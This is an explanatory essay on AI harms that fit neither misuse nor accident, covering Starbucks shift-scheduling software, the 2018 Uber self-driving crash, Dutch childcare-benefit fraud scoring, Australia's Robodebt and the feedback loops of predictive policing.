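# AI harms that are neither misuse nor accident

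## Misuse, accident and the harms left over

People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often sort them into misuse and accident. Misuse is harm that a person or group causes on purpose by using an AI system. An accident is harm from an AI system that behaves in a way its designers did not intend. Some harms are neither. A system can do roughly what its builders specified, for an organisation that means no harm, and still leave people worse off, because the organisation gains from the arrangement or because its competitors leave it little room to act differently. Examples have turned up in fraud detection, policing and social media, but shift scheduling is a simpler one.

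### Scheduling at Starbucks

By 2014 Starbucks and nearly every other large retail and restaurant chain in the United States used software to decide who worked when. Starbucks's software came from Kronos. According to The New York Times' *Working Anything but 9 to 5* (2014), it combined sales patterns with other data to work out which of the chain's 130,000 baristas each store needed, and at which hours. Quartz's *The rise of robot scheduling is a nightmare for low wage workers* quotes Kronos's promise to restaurants that they could "provide outstanding customer service as you control labor costs". A manager who knows when customers will arrive can save money by not scheduling idle hours and by sending people home when sales slow. Across the industry, managers' pay often depended on how efficiently they staffed their stores.

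Customer demand still varied, so workers' hours varied with it. Jannette Navarro, the 22-year-old San Diego barista at the centre of the newspaper's article, rarely learned her shifts more than three days before the working week began. Over the Fourth of July weekend, her store scheduled her to work until 11 p.m. on Friday, from 4 a.m. on Saturday and from 5 a.m. on Sunday. She had put her college degree on hold because she could not commit to class times. She also feared that if she asked for steadier hours, she would get fewer.

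In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) studied cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. She classified the Starbucks case as integration harm, which occurs when a working, well-intended system is put into a setting where its normal operation has bad side effects. On her reading, the tool prioritized cost savings and did not account for workers' need for predictable schedules and incomes, but Starbucks probably did not deploy it to cause hardship.

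The trade press defended the software. Pillar (2015), in *The Inhumanity Of Scheduling Automation*, complained that the newspaper had overlooked Starbucks's mismanagement of controls that Kronos had built into the program. If Pillar is right, responsibility shifts from Kronos, which built the software, to Starbucks, the deployer (the organisation that puts an AI system to use), but that does not make the episode a malfunction.

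### Why neither word fits

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe misuse as the unethical use of AI, with malicious use as the clearest case. Their examples include faked video for political disruption and drones that carry improvised bombs. Hoffmann uses the word more narrowly, for users who turn a system against its developers' intentions. She classes apps that generate fake nude images separately, as "harm by design", because the developer intends the harm too. The wider sense is more useful here because what matters is whether anybody sought the harm, and on the evidence nobody at Starbucks did.

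Accident is harder to rule out than misuse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives a commonly cited definition of accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". In the paper's fuller definition, a designer has an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the deployed system produces harmful and unexpected results. Safety engineers use the word more broadly, for any unplanned loss.

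The Starbucks case fits this definition up to a point. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. It knocks over a vase in its path because its objective doesn't include vases, and it would do so even if it had learned its task perfectly. An objective that covers only one aspect of the world gives no weight to anything else, and a scheduling objective built from forecast demand and labour cost likewise gives no weight to how much notice a barista gets. Amodei and colleagues even remark that side effects are a stand-in for what people really want to avoid, which is negative externalities, or harms to others.

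But the robot's owner presumably owns the vase as well, so a designer who learns that the robot broke it will want a better objective. At Starbucks, the harm fell on the baristas, and the fluctuating hours that hurt them also produced the savings. Raji and Dobbe (2024) make a similar criticism in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They argue that a reward that benefits whoever builds and deploys a system can be inherently harmful to another group, and that those who control the system can pursue that reward knowing this. A definition of accident that depends on the designer's intent assumes a benevolent designer and is of little use when the designer's interests diverge from other people's.

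Whether the harm was an accident also depends on what the company knew. *Concrete Problems* includes "unexpected" in its definition of an accident, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the field, also limits the word to decisions that lead to harm without anyone realising the consequences. Perhaps nobody at Starbucks foresaw Navarro's weekend when the company first installed the software, but after August 2014 the public could read about it. Starbucks reacted at once. Hill (2014), in *Starbucks brews changes to its scheduling algorithm*, reported promises to post hours a week ahead and to make the software more flexible, and the company soon told managers to give ten days' notice.

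The following March, *The Grind* (Sen and Gleason 2015), published for the advocacy group Center for Popular Democracy, reported that 48% of Starbucks workers in an online survey still got their schedules a week or less in advance. The survey covered only a little over 200 workers in the United States, recruited from people who had signed a petition on the same website, so the percentage probably overstates how common the problem was across the chain. It is still good evidence that the practice continued after the publicity. Harm that continues after the people responsible have heard about it is hard to call an accident, but they can foresee a harm without wanting it.

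### Three standards

Distinguishing three standards that a system can meet or miss clears up much of the confusion. The specification is the written or coded statement of what the system should do. The deployer's purpose is what the organisation hopes to get from it. The third standard is the interests of the people affected, who may have had no say in the other two.

A self-driving car that misreads the road and hits someone fails to meet its specification, serve its owner's purpose or keep other people safe. The robot with the box meets its specification by moving the box, but fails its owner, who also wanted the room left intact. An app for faking nude images does what its makers specified and what its user wants, and it hurts the person in the picture, as the user intended. The Starbucks system roughly met its specification and roughly served the company's purpose of staffing stores cheaply,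 but it failed the baristas, though nobody meant to hurt them. Harms of this kind are neither misuse nor accident.

A proxy target is a measurable quantity that a system predicts or optimises in place of what people care about. At Starbucks, forecast traffic and labour cost stood in for a well-run shop. Sen and Gleason's respondents described staffing so thin that they could not give the service the company prides itself on, which head office is very unlikely to have wanted. The deployer's purpose therefore suffered a little too, but the baristas bore most of the damage, and the company got cheaper rotas.

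The condition that nobody sought the harm is hard to apply. Hoffmann treats intent as a spectrum from pure surprise to deliberate injury, with negligence and reckless disregard of harm that anyone could easily have foreseen in between. Placing a case on that spectrum would require knowledge of internal decisions that outsiders rarely have. She counts an unclear case as unintentional unless evidence points the other way, so some of what she classes as integration harm may belong closer to the deliberate end.

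No one knows how many AI harms are neither misuse nor accident. Hoffmann found AI failures in 89 of 200 randomly sampled incidents, far more than she found of any other mechanism, but the database she sampled depends on journalists, who favour spectacular cases. She suspects that it under-represents less dramatic mechanisms such as integration harm.

### Looking further back along the causal chain

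Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that dividing harms into misuse and accident misses much of how technology does damage. Analysts who use this division tend to look only at "the last step in a causal chain", either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in an unintended way. Their remedies also focus on that step: ethical guidelines for users and engineers, limits on plainly dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits. If the chain is longer, policymakers have more places to intervene than they realise.

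Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is the role of Europe's railways in 1914. On one prominent interpretation, the railways helped to cause and widen the First World War, because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the case illustrates this kind of cause but doesn't prove it. They also use the example of an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking which event set the snow moving.

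AI can change the incentives and surroundings in which people act, putting even competent and well-meaning decision-makers under pressure to take risks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best-developed example is nuclear deterrence. A state deters attack by keeping weapons that would survive a first strike. Better collection and processing of data might let a rival track those weapons closely enough to destroy them, and a government that fears this has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims are purely defensive. AI would have made the resulting war more likely even if no AI system were involved in it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this scenario is.

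The other question is how existing incentives shape people's decisions about AI. A company racing a competitor, or an engineer who fears for a project's funding, may accept a risk they would reject without that pressure. If the system then fails, the result looks like a plain accident.

Both questions bear on the threat model, which is a description of who or what could cause harm, by what steps, and to whom. An analyst who considers only malicious users and faulty machines will leave out causes such as a railway timetable. The omission can carry over into an evaluation, which is a test whose result should inform whether and how people use a system. Testers could have compared Kronos's forecasts with actual sales and found them accurate without learning anything about Navarro's week.

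### The Uber crash

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, to show how incentives can shape an AI system. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe countered that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, and that engineers had deliberately switched the braking off. They say the engineers worried that oversensitive brakes would make the car look worse than its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

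Nine months later the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which complicates this account. The car's sensors detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified it as a pedestrian. The label switched between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and each switch erased the object's tracking history, so the software could not predict that Herzberg was walking into the car's lane. It did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

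Uber had programmed its car to wait one second before braking hard, so that the software could check the hazard and the human operator could take over. When the second was up, even the maximum braking Uber allowed could not have prevented a collision. In that situation, the software was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

Uber said it introduced the pause because it was worried about false alarms. A false alarm, or false positive, is a case that a system flags even though it lacks the property in question. The number of false alarms depends partly on the base rate, the share of a population that has the property. If real emergencies make up a tiny share of the moments on the road, even a good detector will produce many false alarms for every true one. Suppressing the brakes for a second therefore made some sense, and the NTSB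 granted that it might be technically reasonable. But the NTSB objected to removing a layer of protection without an adequate replacement.

The car also had emergency braking fitted by its maker, Volvo, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The stated reason was again technical, since the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active and with ideally working sensors. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to under 10 mph before hitting her in the other three.

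The explanation based on incentives still partly holds. In a 2018 investigation, Business Insider reported that a member of Uber's product team had circulated a document allowing only one "bad experience" per ride at a planned demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve sharply. They cited safety, saying that sudden manoeuvres could endanger inattentive drivers nearby, though an employee noted that gentler responses would also make the ride smoother. The unit had meanwhile gone from two operators per car to one, which let it log more miles without hiring more people, and some employees earned bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. This doesn't show that commercial pressure caused the engineers to disable hard braking, but it does suggest that the safety argument and the aim of a smooth ride happened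 to favour the same decision, and that few people in the unit had a reason to ask whether they should.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while she was looking at her phone. Among the contributing factors, it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Raji and Dobbe note the investigation's finding that managers could review how operators behaved on their trips but rarely did. Billeaud (2023) reported in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* that the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had earlier declined to charge Uber.

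By the three standards, the crash is only partly a case of leftover harm. The software mistook a woman for a vehicle, which is an ordinary failure and can fairly be called an accident. But the choices that left one distracted person as the last safeguard had other causes, which a better classifier would not have removed.

### Replacing one actor

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the misuse, accident and structural perspectives by what someone taking each would want to change. Someone concerned with misuse would want to change a malicious person's motives or access, while someone concerned with accidents would want a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. On the structural perspective, the risk in many situations would stay about the same whichever single agent improved. One can test for this by imagining one actor replaced with a careful, well-meaning one and asking whether the risk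 remains. Structural risk is then risk that comes from incentives and relations among several actors and would remain largely unchanged if one of them behaved differently. Later writers dispute how broadly the term "structural" should apply.

The Uber crash meets this test only moderately well. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or soften the impact, so one person's conduct mattered a great deal that night. It matters less over many nights, because Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and a more conscientious recruit would have faced the same tedium. The NTSB regarded long spells of distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people who supervise a mostly reliable machine to stop watching it.

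A kinder store manager at Starbucks could have given workers more notice of their schedules. 18% of Sen and Gleason's respondents got their schedules three weeks ahead, and the amount of notice seemed to depend on the individual manager. But managers also had to keep within a tight labour budget, and could not offer steady full-time hours that it did not cover. Replacing Kronos with another vendor would have changed less. Almost every large chain was buying this kind of software, and a vendor that refused to help cut labour costs would have had trouble finding customers.

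The promises Starbucks made in August 2014 come close to a real-world version of the test, because the company's leaders said they supported better schedules and many stores carried on as before. Sen and Gleason attribute this to the pressure to minimise labour costs, which took precedence over the new policy. But leaders who announce a reform without changing the budgets are not quite the careful actor that the test requires. Starbucks's trade was also unusually easy to predict, with 45% of transactions falling before 11 a.m., and managers in at least twelve states had already begun posting schedules three weeks ahead. A determined head office could probably have fixed much of the problem on its own. If steadier hours cost more, Starbucks would have been competing with chains that did not pay for them, and it is unclear how much that would have hurt the company.

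The Starbucks case therefore counts as structural for the barista's manager, but much less clearly for the board. Harms that are neither misuse nor accident include more than structural risks. Some persist because many organisations keep one another from changing, and others because a single organisation could act differently but has no strong reason to.

The structural view recommends changing the rules for every employer at once, and New York City tried this. Its 2017 Fair Workweek Law gives workers a right to predictable schedules. In December 2025 the city announced, in *Mayor Adams, DCWP Announce $38 Million Settlement With Starbucks* (2025), that investigators had found more than 500,000 violations at over 300 Starbucks stores. The violations concern the schedules, whatever tool managers used to make them, so they are not evidence about the Kronos program of 2014. But they do show the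 same kind of harm to people who worked there between July 2021 and July 2024, years after the promises of 2014 and under a law written to prevent it. According to Restaurant Dive, the settlement totaled $38.9 million, with $3.4 million in civil penalties and the rest going to more than 15,000 workers.

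## Fraud scoring and who pays for a false accusation

Fraud scores rank benefit claims by how likely they are to be fraudulent or mistaken. Tax and welfare offices that cannot check every claim use these scores to decide which ones their staff should look at. Starbucks's software saved the company money by passing the uncertainty of customer demand on to its baristas. Fraud scoring can create a similar but stronger incentive, because a public agency that wrongly accuses someone may end up keeping that person's money.

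### From old case files to new debts

Agency staff have investigated some past claims and recorded each as correct or incorrect. These records become training labels, the answers a model should learn to reproduce. The model compares each new claim with the old ones and gives it a score. The agency sets a threshold, which may be a fixed score or the number of cases its staff can handle, and investigators check the claims above it. If they decide the agency has paid too much, it stops the benefit, demands money back or does both.

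The Dutch tax authority used a system called the risk classification model to check applications for childcare benefits. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model gave each application points on several dozen risk factors and added them up to get a risk score. The more an application resembled ones that staff had earlier classed as inaccurate, the higher it scored. The system approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, who could label the applicant a fraudster but could not see why the score was high. Being selected for review also immediately suspended the applicant's payments.

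The model used inaccuracy as a proxy for fraud. A parent who forgets a signature and a parent who invents a child both file an inaccurate application, and a model trained on such labels cannot distinguish between them. The tax authority called the model a check for inaccuracy, but Amnesty International counts it as fraud monitoring because the authority's policy documents treated such checks as a way to catch both errors and abuse early.

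Rotterdam used a more elaborate model, built with help from the consulting firm Accenture, to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. Between 2017 and 2021, officials investigated an average of about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people a year. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes how journalists obtained the code and eventually the model. It had 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills, the length of a person's last relationship and whether the person played sports. It also used caseworkers' comments, so a remark about someone's low self-esteem, perhaps written out of concern, could count as grounds for suspicion. Of dozens of cities, only Rotterdam agreed to share its code, so there is no particular reason to think its model was worse than the others.

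### Why most flags fall on honest people

Suppose 10,000 people claim a benefit and 3% of the claims are fraudulent. A fairly good model might flag 70% of the fraudulent claims and 10% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Honest claims | 970 | 8,730 | 9,700 |
| All claims | 1,180 | 8,820 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,180 flags, 210 (about 18%) are correct and 970 are false positives. An official could truthfully say that the model clears 90% of honest claimants, even though more than four in five of the people it flags are honest, because the base rate of fraud is so low.

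A stricter threshold flags fewer honest claims but misses more fraud. If the agency raises the threshold until the model flags only 2% of honest claims, and the model then catches 40% of the fraud, there are 120 correct flags and 194 false ones. About 38% of flags are now correct, but 180 fraudsters go unnoticed instead of 90.

The result also depends heavily on the base rate, which is disputed. Consulting firms, which often sell these systems, put welfare fraud at close to 5% of spending, while some national audit offices estimate 0.2% to 0.4%, according to Lighthouse Reports. These are shares of spending, not claims, but if the same rates applied to claims, the flags from the model in the table would be right about 27% of the time at the consultants' figure and about 2% at an auditor's figure of 0.3%. If the auditors are right, an agency that believes the higher figure will greatly overestimate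 how accurate its flags are.

Scoring can still be useful. An agency that picked 1,180 claims at random would find about 35 frauds, while the model finds six times as many for the same amount of work. That is the best argument for these systems, but it holds only if the model beats chance by a wide margin. Experts who examined Rotterdam's model concluded that it performed little better than random selection. A model like that loses most of the efficiency gain and still singles out particular kinds of people for investigation.

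### When a mistake pays

Whether a hit rate of 18% is acceptable depends on what happens to the other 82%, and the agency's answer may differ from everyone else's. Let *p* be the chance that a given claim is fraudulent. Let *R* be the sum the agency recovers from a fraudster, *r* the sum it recovers from a wrongly accused person who cannot contest the decision, and *c* the cost of a check. On average, a flag brings in *pR* from the guilty and (1 − *p*)*r* from the innocent, so the agency gains by flagging a claim whenever

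*pR* + (1 − *p*)*r* > *c*.

Now let *H* be the harm that a false accusation does to the person accused, over and above the money taken. The money itself drops out of the sum, since the claimant loses exactly what the agency gains. Counting the harm, flagging pays only when

*pR* > (1 − *p*)*H* + *c*.

In another illustrative case, *R* is €3,000, *r* is €1,500, *c* is €300 and *H* is €5,000. Under the first rule, the agency gains from flagging everybody, because even a claimant who is certainly honest (*p* = 0) brings in €1,500 for a check that costs €300. The second rule requires 3,000*p* to exceed 5,000(1 − *p*) + 300, so *p* must be above about 66%. If *H* already includes the €1,500, the threshold drops only to about 58%.

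With these numbers, the agency collects €630,000 from fraudsters and €1,455,000 from honest people across the 1,180 flags in the table. After paying €354,000 for the checks, it is about €1.7 million ahead, and 70% of what it collected came from honest people. If we count the harm and leave out the transfer, the same operation produces a loss of about €4.6 million.

When *r* exceeds *c*, the agency makes money by checking honest people. The average *r* includes those it checks and clears, so if one in five of the honest people it checks ends up paying €1,500, *r* is €300 and these checks already cover their own cost. A working appeals process would push *r* towards zero, so the agency would no longer make money from its errors and would gain only from checking claims with at least a 10% chance of fraud. That threshold is still far below 66%, because the agency does not bear *H*.

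*H* also depends on how the agency responds to a flag. If somebody only phones to ask for a missing document, and payments continue in the meantime, the harm might be closer to €100. Flagging would then be worthwhile at any *p* above about 13%, and the model in the table, with 18% of its flags correct, would meet that threshold on average. The agency's response therefore matters at least as much as the quality of its model.

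Agencies are not run for profit, and officials do not keep the money they reclaim. The sums therefore reflect an incentive only where somebody judges an office by the money it brings in, as happened in the Netherlands.

### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Netherlands introduced its childcare allowance in 2005. The state pays part of the cost of registered childcare in advance, up to 96% for low-income households, and works out the exact entitlement later. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, explains that the law had no hardship clause for extreme cases. The Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest administrative court, had recommended one. The cabinet declined, in effect because the benefits office made so many payments that it needed to run like a machine.

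In spring 2013, the press reported that a Bulgarian gang had collected Dutch housing and healthcare benefits using fake addresses. Politicians demanded action, and Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister responsible for benefits, told staff that the fraud had to stop. The tax authority began to check many more applications before paying, and used the risk classification model to select the suspicious ones.

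One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that this had made the processing discriminatory, at least from March 2016 to October 2018. The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. That seems wrong, since the indicator divides applicants by nationality whether or not the model also distinguishes Ghanaians from Germans. Officials also searched by nationality outside the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. If all the original suspects were guilty, they made up about 2% of those investigated.

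The money came from what officials called a business case, which gave the benefits office €25 million a year for extra monitoring, enough for about 100 full-time staff. The office had to earn that sum back every year by reducing the amount of benefit wrongly awarded. The arrangement lasted until 2019. An official advisory committee later called the business case an entirely inappropriate incentive that had led to a form of moral corruption. Weekers told the inquiry that he had known of the plan but not how the office would meet it, and that if it had worked as a target, it was a perverse incentive.

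The office's former director, Gerard Blankestijn, disagreed, testifying that the money came from regular work, such as refusing applicants who did not live in the country and had no entitlement. That may well be true of much of it, and the inquiry's account does not show any official accusing a parent in order to reach €25 million. But the target did affect parents' chances of correcting a mistake. When Blankestijn's successor took over in December 2018, she had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks because the staff who should have handled them had spent the previous months on monitoring so that the office could complete the business case.

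#### Full repayment for small errors

A policy called "all or nothing" made a false or trivial accusation so expensive. If a parent had missed a signature or had not paid the full required personal contribution, the office reclaimed the allowance for the entire year, even though the parent had already spent it on childcare. The law did not clearly require this. In 2009 the government's lawyer had advised that the office could instead reduce the allowance and judge each case on its merits, adding that the strict reading was arguable. The office chose the strict reading, and the Council of State allowed it until October 2019.

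In the two inequalities, "all or nothing" raised *r* from the value of a small error to a year's benefits, and the courts kept it at that level. The poorest families received the largest allowances, so they also faced the largest repayment demands. Dutch officials had a rule of thumb that a high allowance meant a high risk.

Parents who could not pay could ask for affordable instalments, unless the office decided that they had acted with malice or gross negligence. Those parents had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, and the office could seize their cars or force the sale of their homes if they fell behind. It labelled some 25,000 to 35,000 people this way between 2012 and 2019. When the government later checked a random sample, it found the label unjustified in 94% of cases by present-day criteria. Some of these parents may still have been at fault, since the reasons included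 poor record-keeping and a failure to tell parents the grounds, but the office had rarely established the misconduct it was punishing.

A February 2016 memo proposed going further and applying the label, without any check, to every parent who owed more than €3,000. The aim was to clear a backlog of 7,000 requests for payment plans. Amnesty International describes this as the office's actual practice, but the Dutch House of Representatives could establish only that someone had proposed it.

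#### Suspicion without a model

The model was one of several ways people came under suspicion, and *Xenophobic Machines* itself treats it as a small part of the scandal. Some of the best-documented victims were suspected because of tip-offs about their childcare provider. A special team investigated the provider, and the benefits office then stopped payments to all the provider's clients and made them prove their entitlement.

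In the CAF 11 case, the office decided on 10 April 2014 to stop payments to about 302 parents. Investigators did not visit the childminding agency until late May, and they and the prosecutors then agreed that there was no evidence of fraud there. The office pursued the parents anyway. By 24 December 2019, the government had compensated 280 of the 287 parents it counted in the case.

Senior officials assumed that 80% of the parents in such groups were "bad" and 20% "good". At a *p* of 80%, even the rule that counts the harm would allow the office to act. But nobody had any data to support the figure, as the managing director who used it told the inquiry. He said he had meant it as a warning that the innocent would suffer with the guilty. His superiors accepted the approach and noted that they should tell politicians about the dilemma. The note stayed on a list of action points for a long time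 and then disappeared. In February 2014, the same management team had also lowered the threshold for stopping benefits from serious doubt to reasonable doubt.

"Accident" also does not fit the case, because the officials knew that their method would harm honest parents, even if they badly underestimated how many and how severely. It isn't plausible that they wanted to ruin those parents. The nationality indicator is closer to deliberate, because somebody chose it, and Amnesty reads it as evidence that the designers expected foreigners to cheat more.

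#### The government's fall and the cost of redress

The inquiry reported in December 2020, and the whole cabinet resigned the following month. The government admitted that parents with a foreign or second nationality had been more likely to face investigation, and promised at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021, according to Amnesty International, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward and 19,000 had received the money. Amnesty objected that a fixed sum did not reflect individual losses or remedy the discrimination.

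Those first 19,000 payments totaled at least €570 million, nearly 23 times the annual budget in the business case. The final bill will be far higher. In May 2026 a Dutch state commission wrote that repairing and compensating for damage from government profiling can cost billions. So the public paid for *H* years after the benefits office had recorded its savings.

#### Could one better official have stopped it?

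In late 2012 Weekers wanted parents in one disputed case to pay only the personal contributions they had missed. Then the Council of State upheld recovery of the full amount, his officials told him that he no longer had a legal alternative, and he gave way. His successor, Eric Wiebes, supported a similar relaxation of the rule in 2014, but dropped it when officials at the social affairs ministry, which was responsible for the policy, did not favour it. The Dutch House of Representatives concluded that the administrators and the courts had reinforced each other for years.

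On this evidence, the harm was structural from the point of view of any one minister, but less so from that of the benefits office. The office chose the strict reading in 2009 against its lawyer's advice and went to court to have it confirmed. A more careful office could probably have prevented most of the damage before the judges ruled. Parliament could also have added a hardship clause at any time between 2005 and 2019.

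### Robodebt, where the sum itself was wrong

Amnesty International also cites Australia's Robodebt scheme against automated risk profiling, but the scheme failed in a different way. From 2015, the Australian government compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported with their annual tax records. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight. Where the government had no fortnightly figures, it divided the year's income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

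For example, a person might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose the job and correctly claim benefits in the second half. Averaging that income over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. The claimant then seems to have hidden A$13,000 of income and is treated as owing the government money unless they can prove otherwise with old payslips.

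Unlike a risk score, which is a guess that an investigator can check, Robodebt's output was a debt, and it was likely to be false for anyone with uneven earnings. A better threshold would not have helped, because the error was in what the system was specified to calculate. The method was also unlawful, as the government conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019. In 2020 the government settled a class action, paying A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds and cancelled debts. A Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

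Both countries nonetheless left it to the accused to disprove the claim. Robodebt also shows that automation can reduce *c*, the cost of an accusation, almost to nothing, because a computer can raise a debt without anyone opening the file. Accusing honest people is then profitable even if the average amount recovered from them is small.

### Should agencies stop scoring people?

Supporters of scoring argue that it makes decisions more consistent and puts scarce investigators where they are most useful. Some also think that the checks do little harm. Annika Jacobsen, head of the data-mining unit at Denmark's benefits authority, doubted that running someone's data through a machine counted as a violation. "What is a violation of the citizen, really?" she asked in an interview for the Lighthouse Reports investigation. Her argument is reasonable if most people who are flagged face no consequences,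 and Copenhagen takes up only 13% of the cases her unit flags, but it is much weaker where a flag suspends payments.

In October 2026 an opposition MP asked the British government how many benefit claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals the Department for Work and Pensions had upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic, such as race or disability. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The word "directly" leaves open the possibility that a model picks claims for review and a member of staff then makes the referral, and reviewers often defer to a model's score. The reply also mentions expanding reviews of claims "at risk of being incorrect" without explaining how the department identifies them,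 and it gives none of the rates the MP requested.

The same answer puts benefit fraud at 2.2%, down from a peak of 3.0%. If that were the share of fraudulent claims, fewer than 14% of the flags from the model in the table would be right. The department has also promised gross savings of £14.6 billion from its work on fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030–31. That is far more than the sum in the Dutch business case, but the two may not be comparable, because the department's figure covers many activities and the answer doesn't tie any office's budget to it. Still, a savings target gives the department a reason to recover money, and it would be useful to know how it counts money it later has to give back.

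In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on risk profiling in social security, policing and migration, whether the system learns from data or follows fixed rules, and even if a human makes the final decision. Its *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that because fraud is hard to observe, agencies train their models on substitutes, using whatever administrative data they already have, and that those data reflect earlier decisions about whom to suspect. The organisation also found remarkably little published evidence that the systems work. The statement accompanying the call, *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026), adds that the data needed to predict fraud accurately do not exist and never will.

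That last claim goes further than the evidence. Rotterdam's model was poor, but that does not prove a good one is impossible. Judging by the sums above, even a mediocre model could be worth using if a flag led to nothing worse than a phone call. The objection about discrimination is harder to answer. A single check may be harmless, but if every agency's model flags the same people, they face repeated checks, which a calculation that treats each flag separately does not count. Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, Smart Check, but abandoned it after a pilot.

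After the childcare scandal, the Dutch government set up a state commission against discrimination and racism, the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, which reached a similar conclusion in *Principes voor profilering* (May 2026). The commission called on the state to halt its current uses of data-driven profiling and limit their spread. Agencies could instead check everyone or choose people at random. If the government continues profiling, the commission wants it to prove that each system has no direct or indirect discriminatory effects. The commission does not object to collecting data as such, which can help reveal inequality.

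In the example, random checks would find only 35 frauds, while the model finds 210. But the commission notes that agencies often cannot demonstrate the advantage they claim for profiling, and without a random sample they have no good way to measure it. They could also use the sample to estimate the base rate, which the Dutch officials had assumed was 80%. Short of a ban, a sensible minimum would be for any agency that uses scores to also check some claims at random and publish both hit rates.

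The commission repeated its advice in its final report in June. According to Advalvas' *Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude* (2026), the commission pointed to DUO, the student finance agency, whose fraud checks on grants for students living away from home had fallen mainly on those with a migration background. The next day, *Motie van het lid Beckerman* (Beckerman, 2026) asked the Dutch parliament to have the government carry out the commission's recommendations.

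Ending the use of scores would not by itself make enforcement fair. In October 2026, Dutch media reported on an internal analysis at the UWV, the agency that pays unemployment benefits. The analysis found that the agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly than others (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*). The agency's board had had the analysis since December 2025. It is unclear whether a scoring system played any part.

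## Predictive policing and data made by the police's own decisions

Predictive policing uses crime records to forecast either where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. Officers create many of these records themselves, so police forces have a similar problem to welfare agencies, which train fraud models on cases that their own staff chose to investigate.

Place-based systems mark small areas for officers to patrol. The best known is PredPol, which its maker renamed Geolitica in 2021. Person-based systems rank individuals, as Chicago's police did with their Strategic Subject List of people at high risk of involvement in gun violence. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016) describes the case of Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Chicagoan with no record of violence. He learned he was on the list when an officer visited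 him and warned him not to commit further crimes.

### What a crime record measures

A crime enters police records when somebody reports it or an officer comes across it. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) calls these "reported" and "discovered" incidents. Officers can discover crime only where they are, so the number of records from a neighbourhood depends on both how much crime happens there and how much time officers spend looking for it.

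Police records can differ greatly from the actual amount of drug crime, because few of the people involved have any reason to call the police. In Oakland, California, the area with the most drug records had 609, while an area that Ensign and colleagues picked at random had 7. Estimates based on a national health survey put drug use at about 3.7 incidents a day in the first area and 2.4 in the second. The first area had 87 times as many records as the second, but probably only about 1.6 times as much drug use.

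Crime reports from the public are uneven too. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) cites government figures that only 41% of victims of violent crime told the police, and that white victims were less likely to do so than Black or Hispanic victims. But where the police choose to patrol affects victims' reports much less than it affects drug arrests.

### How the loop works

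Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but by chance the police hold 11 records from one and 10 from the other. They have one patrol, and each day they send it to the district with more records because they forecast more crime there. The patrol records one crime a day wherever it goes, and nobody records anything in the other district. After 100 days the police hold 111 records from the first district and 10 from the second. Someone who saw only the records could conclude that the first district has about eleven times as much crime and that the forecast was right every day.

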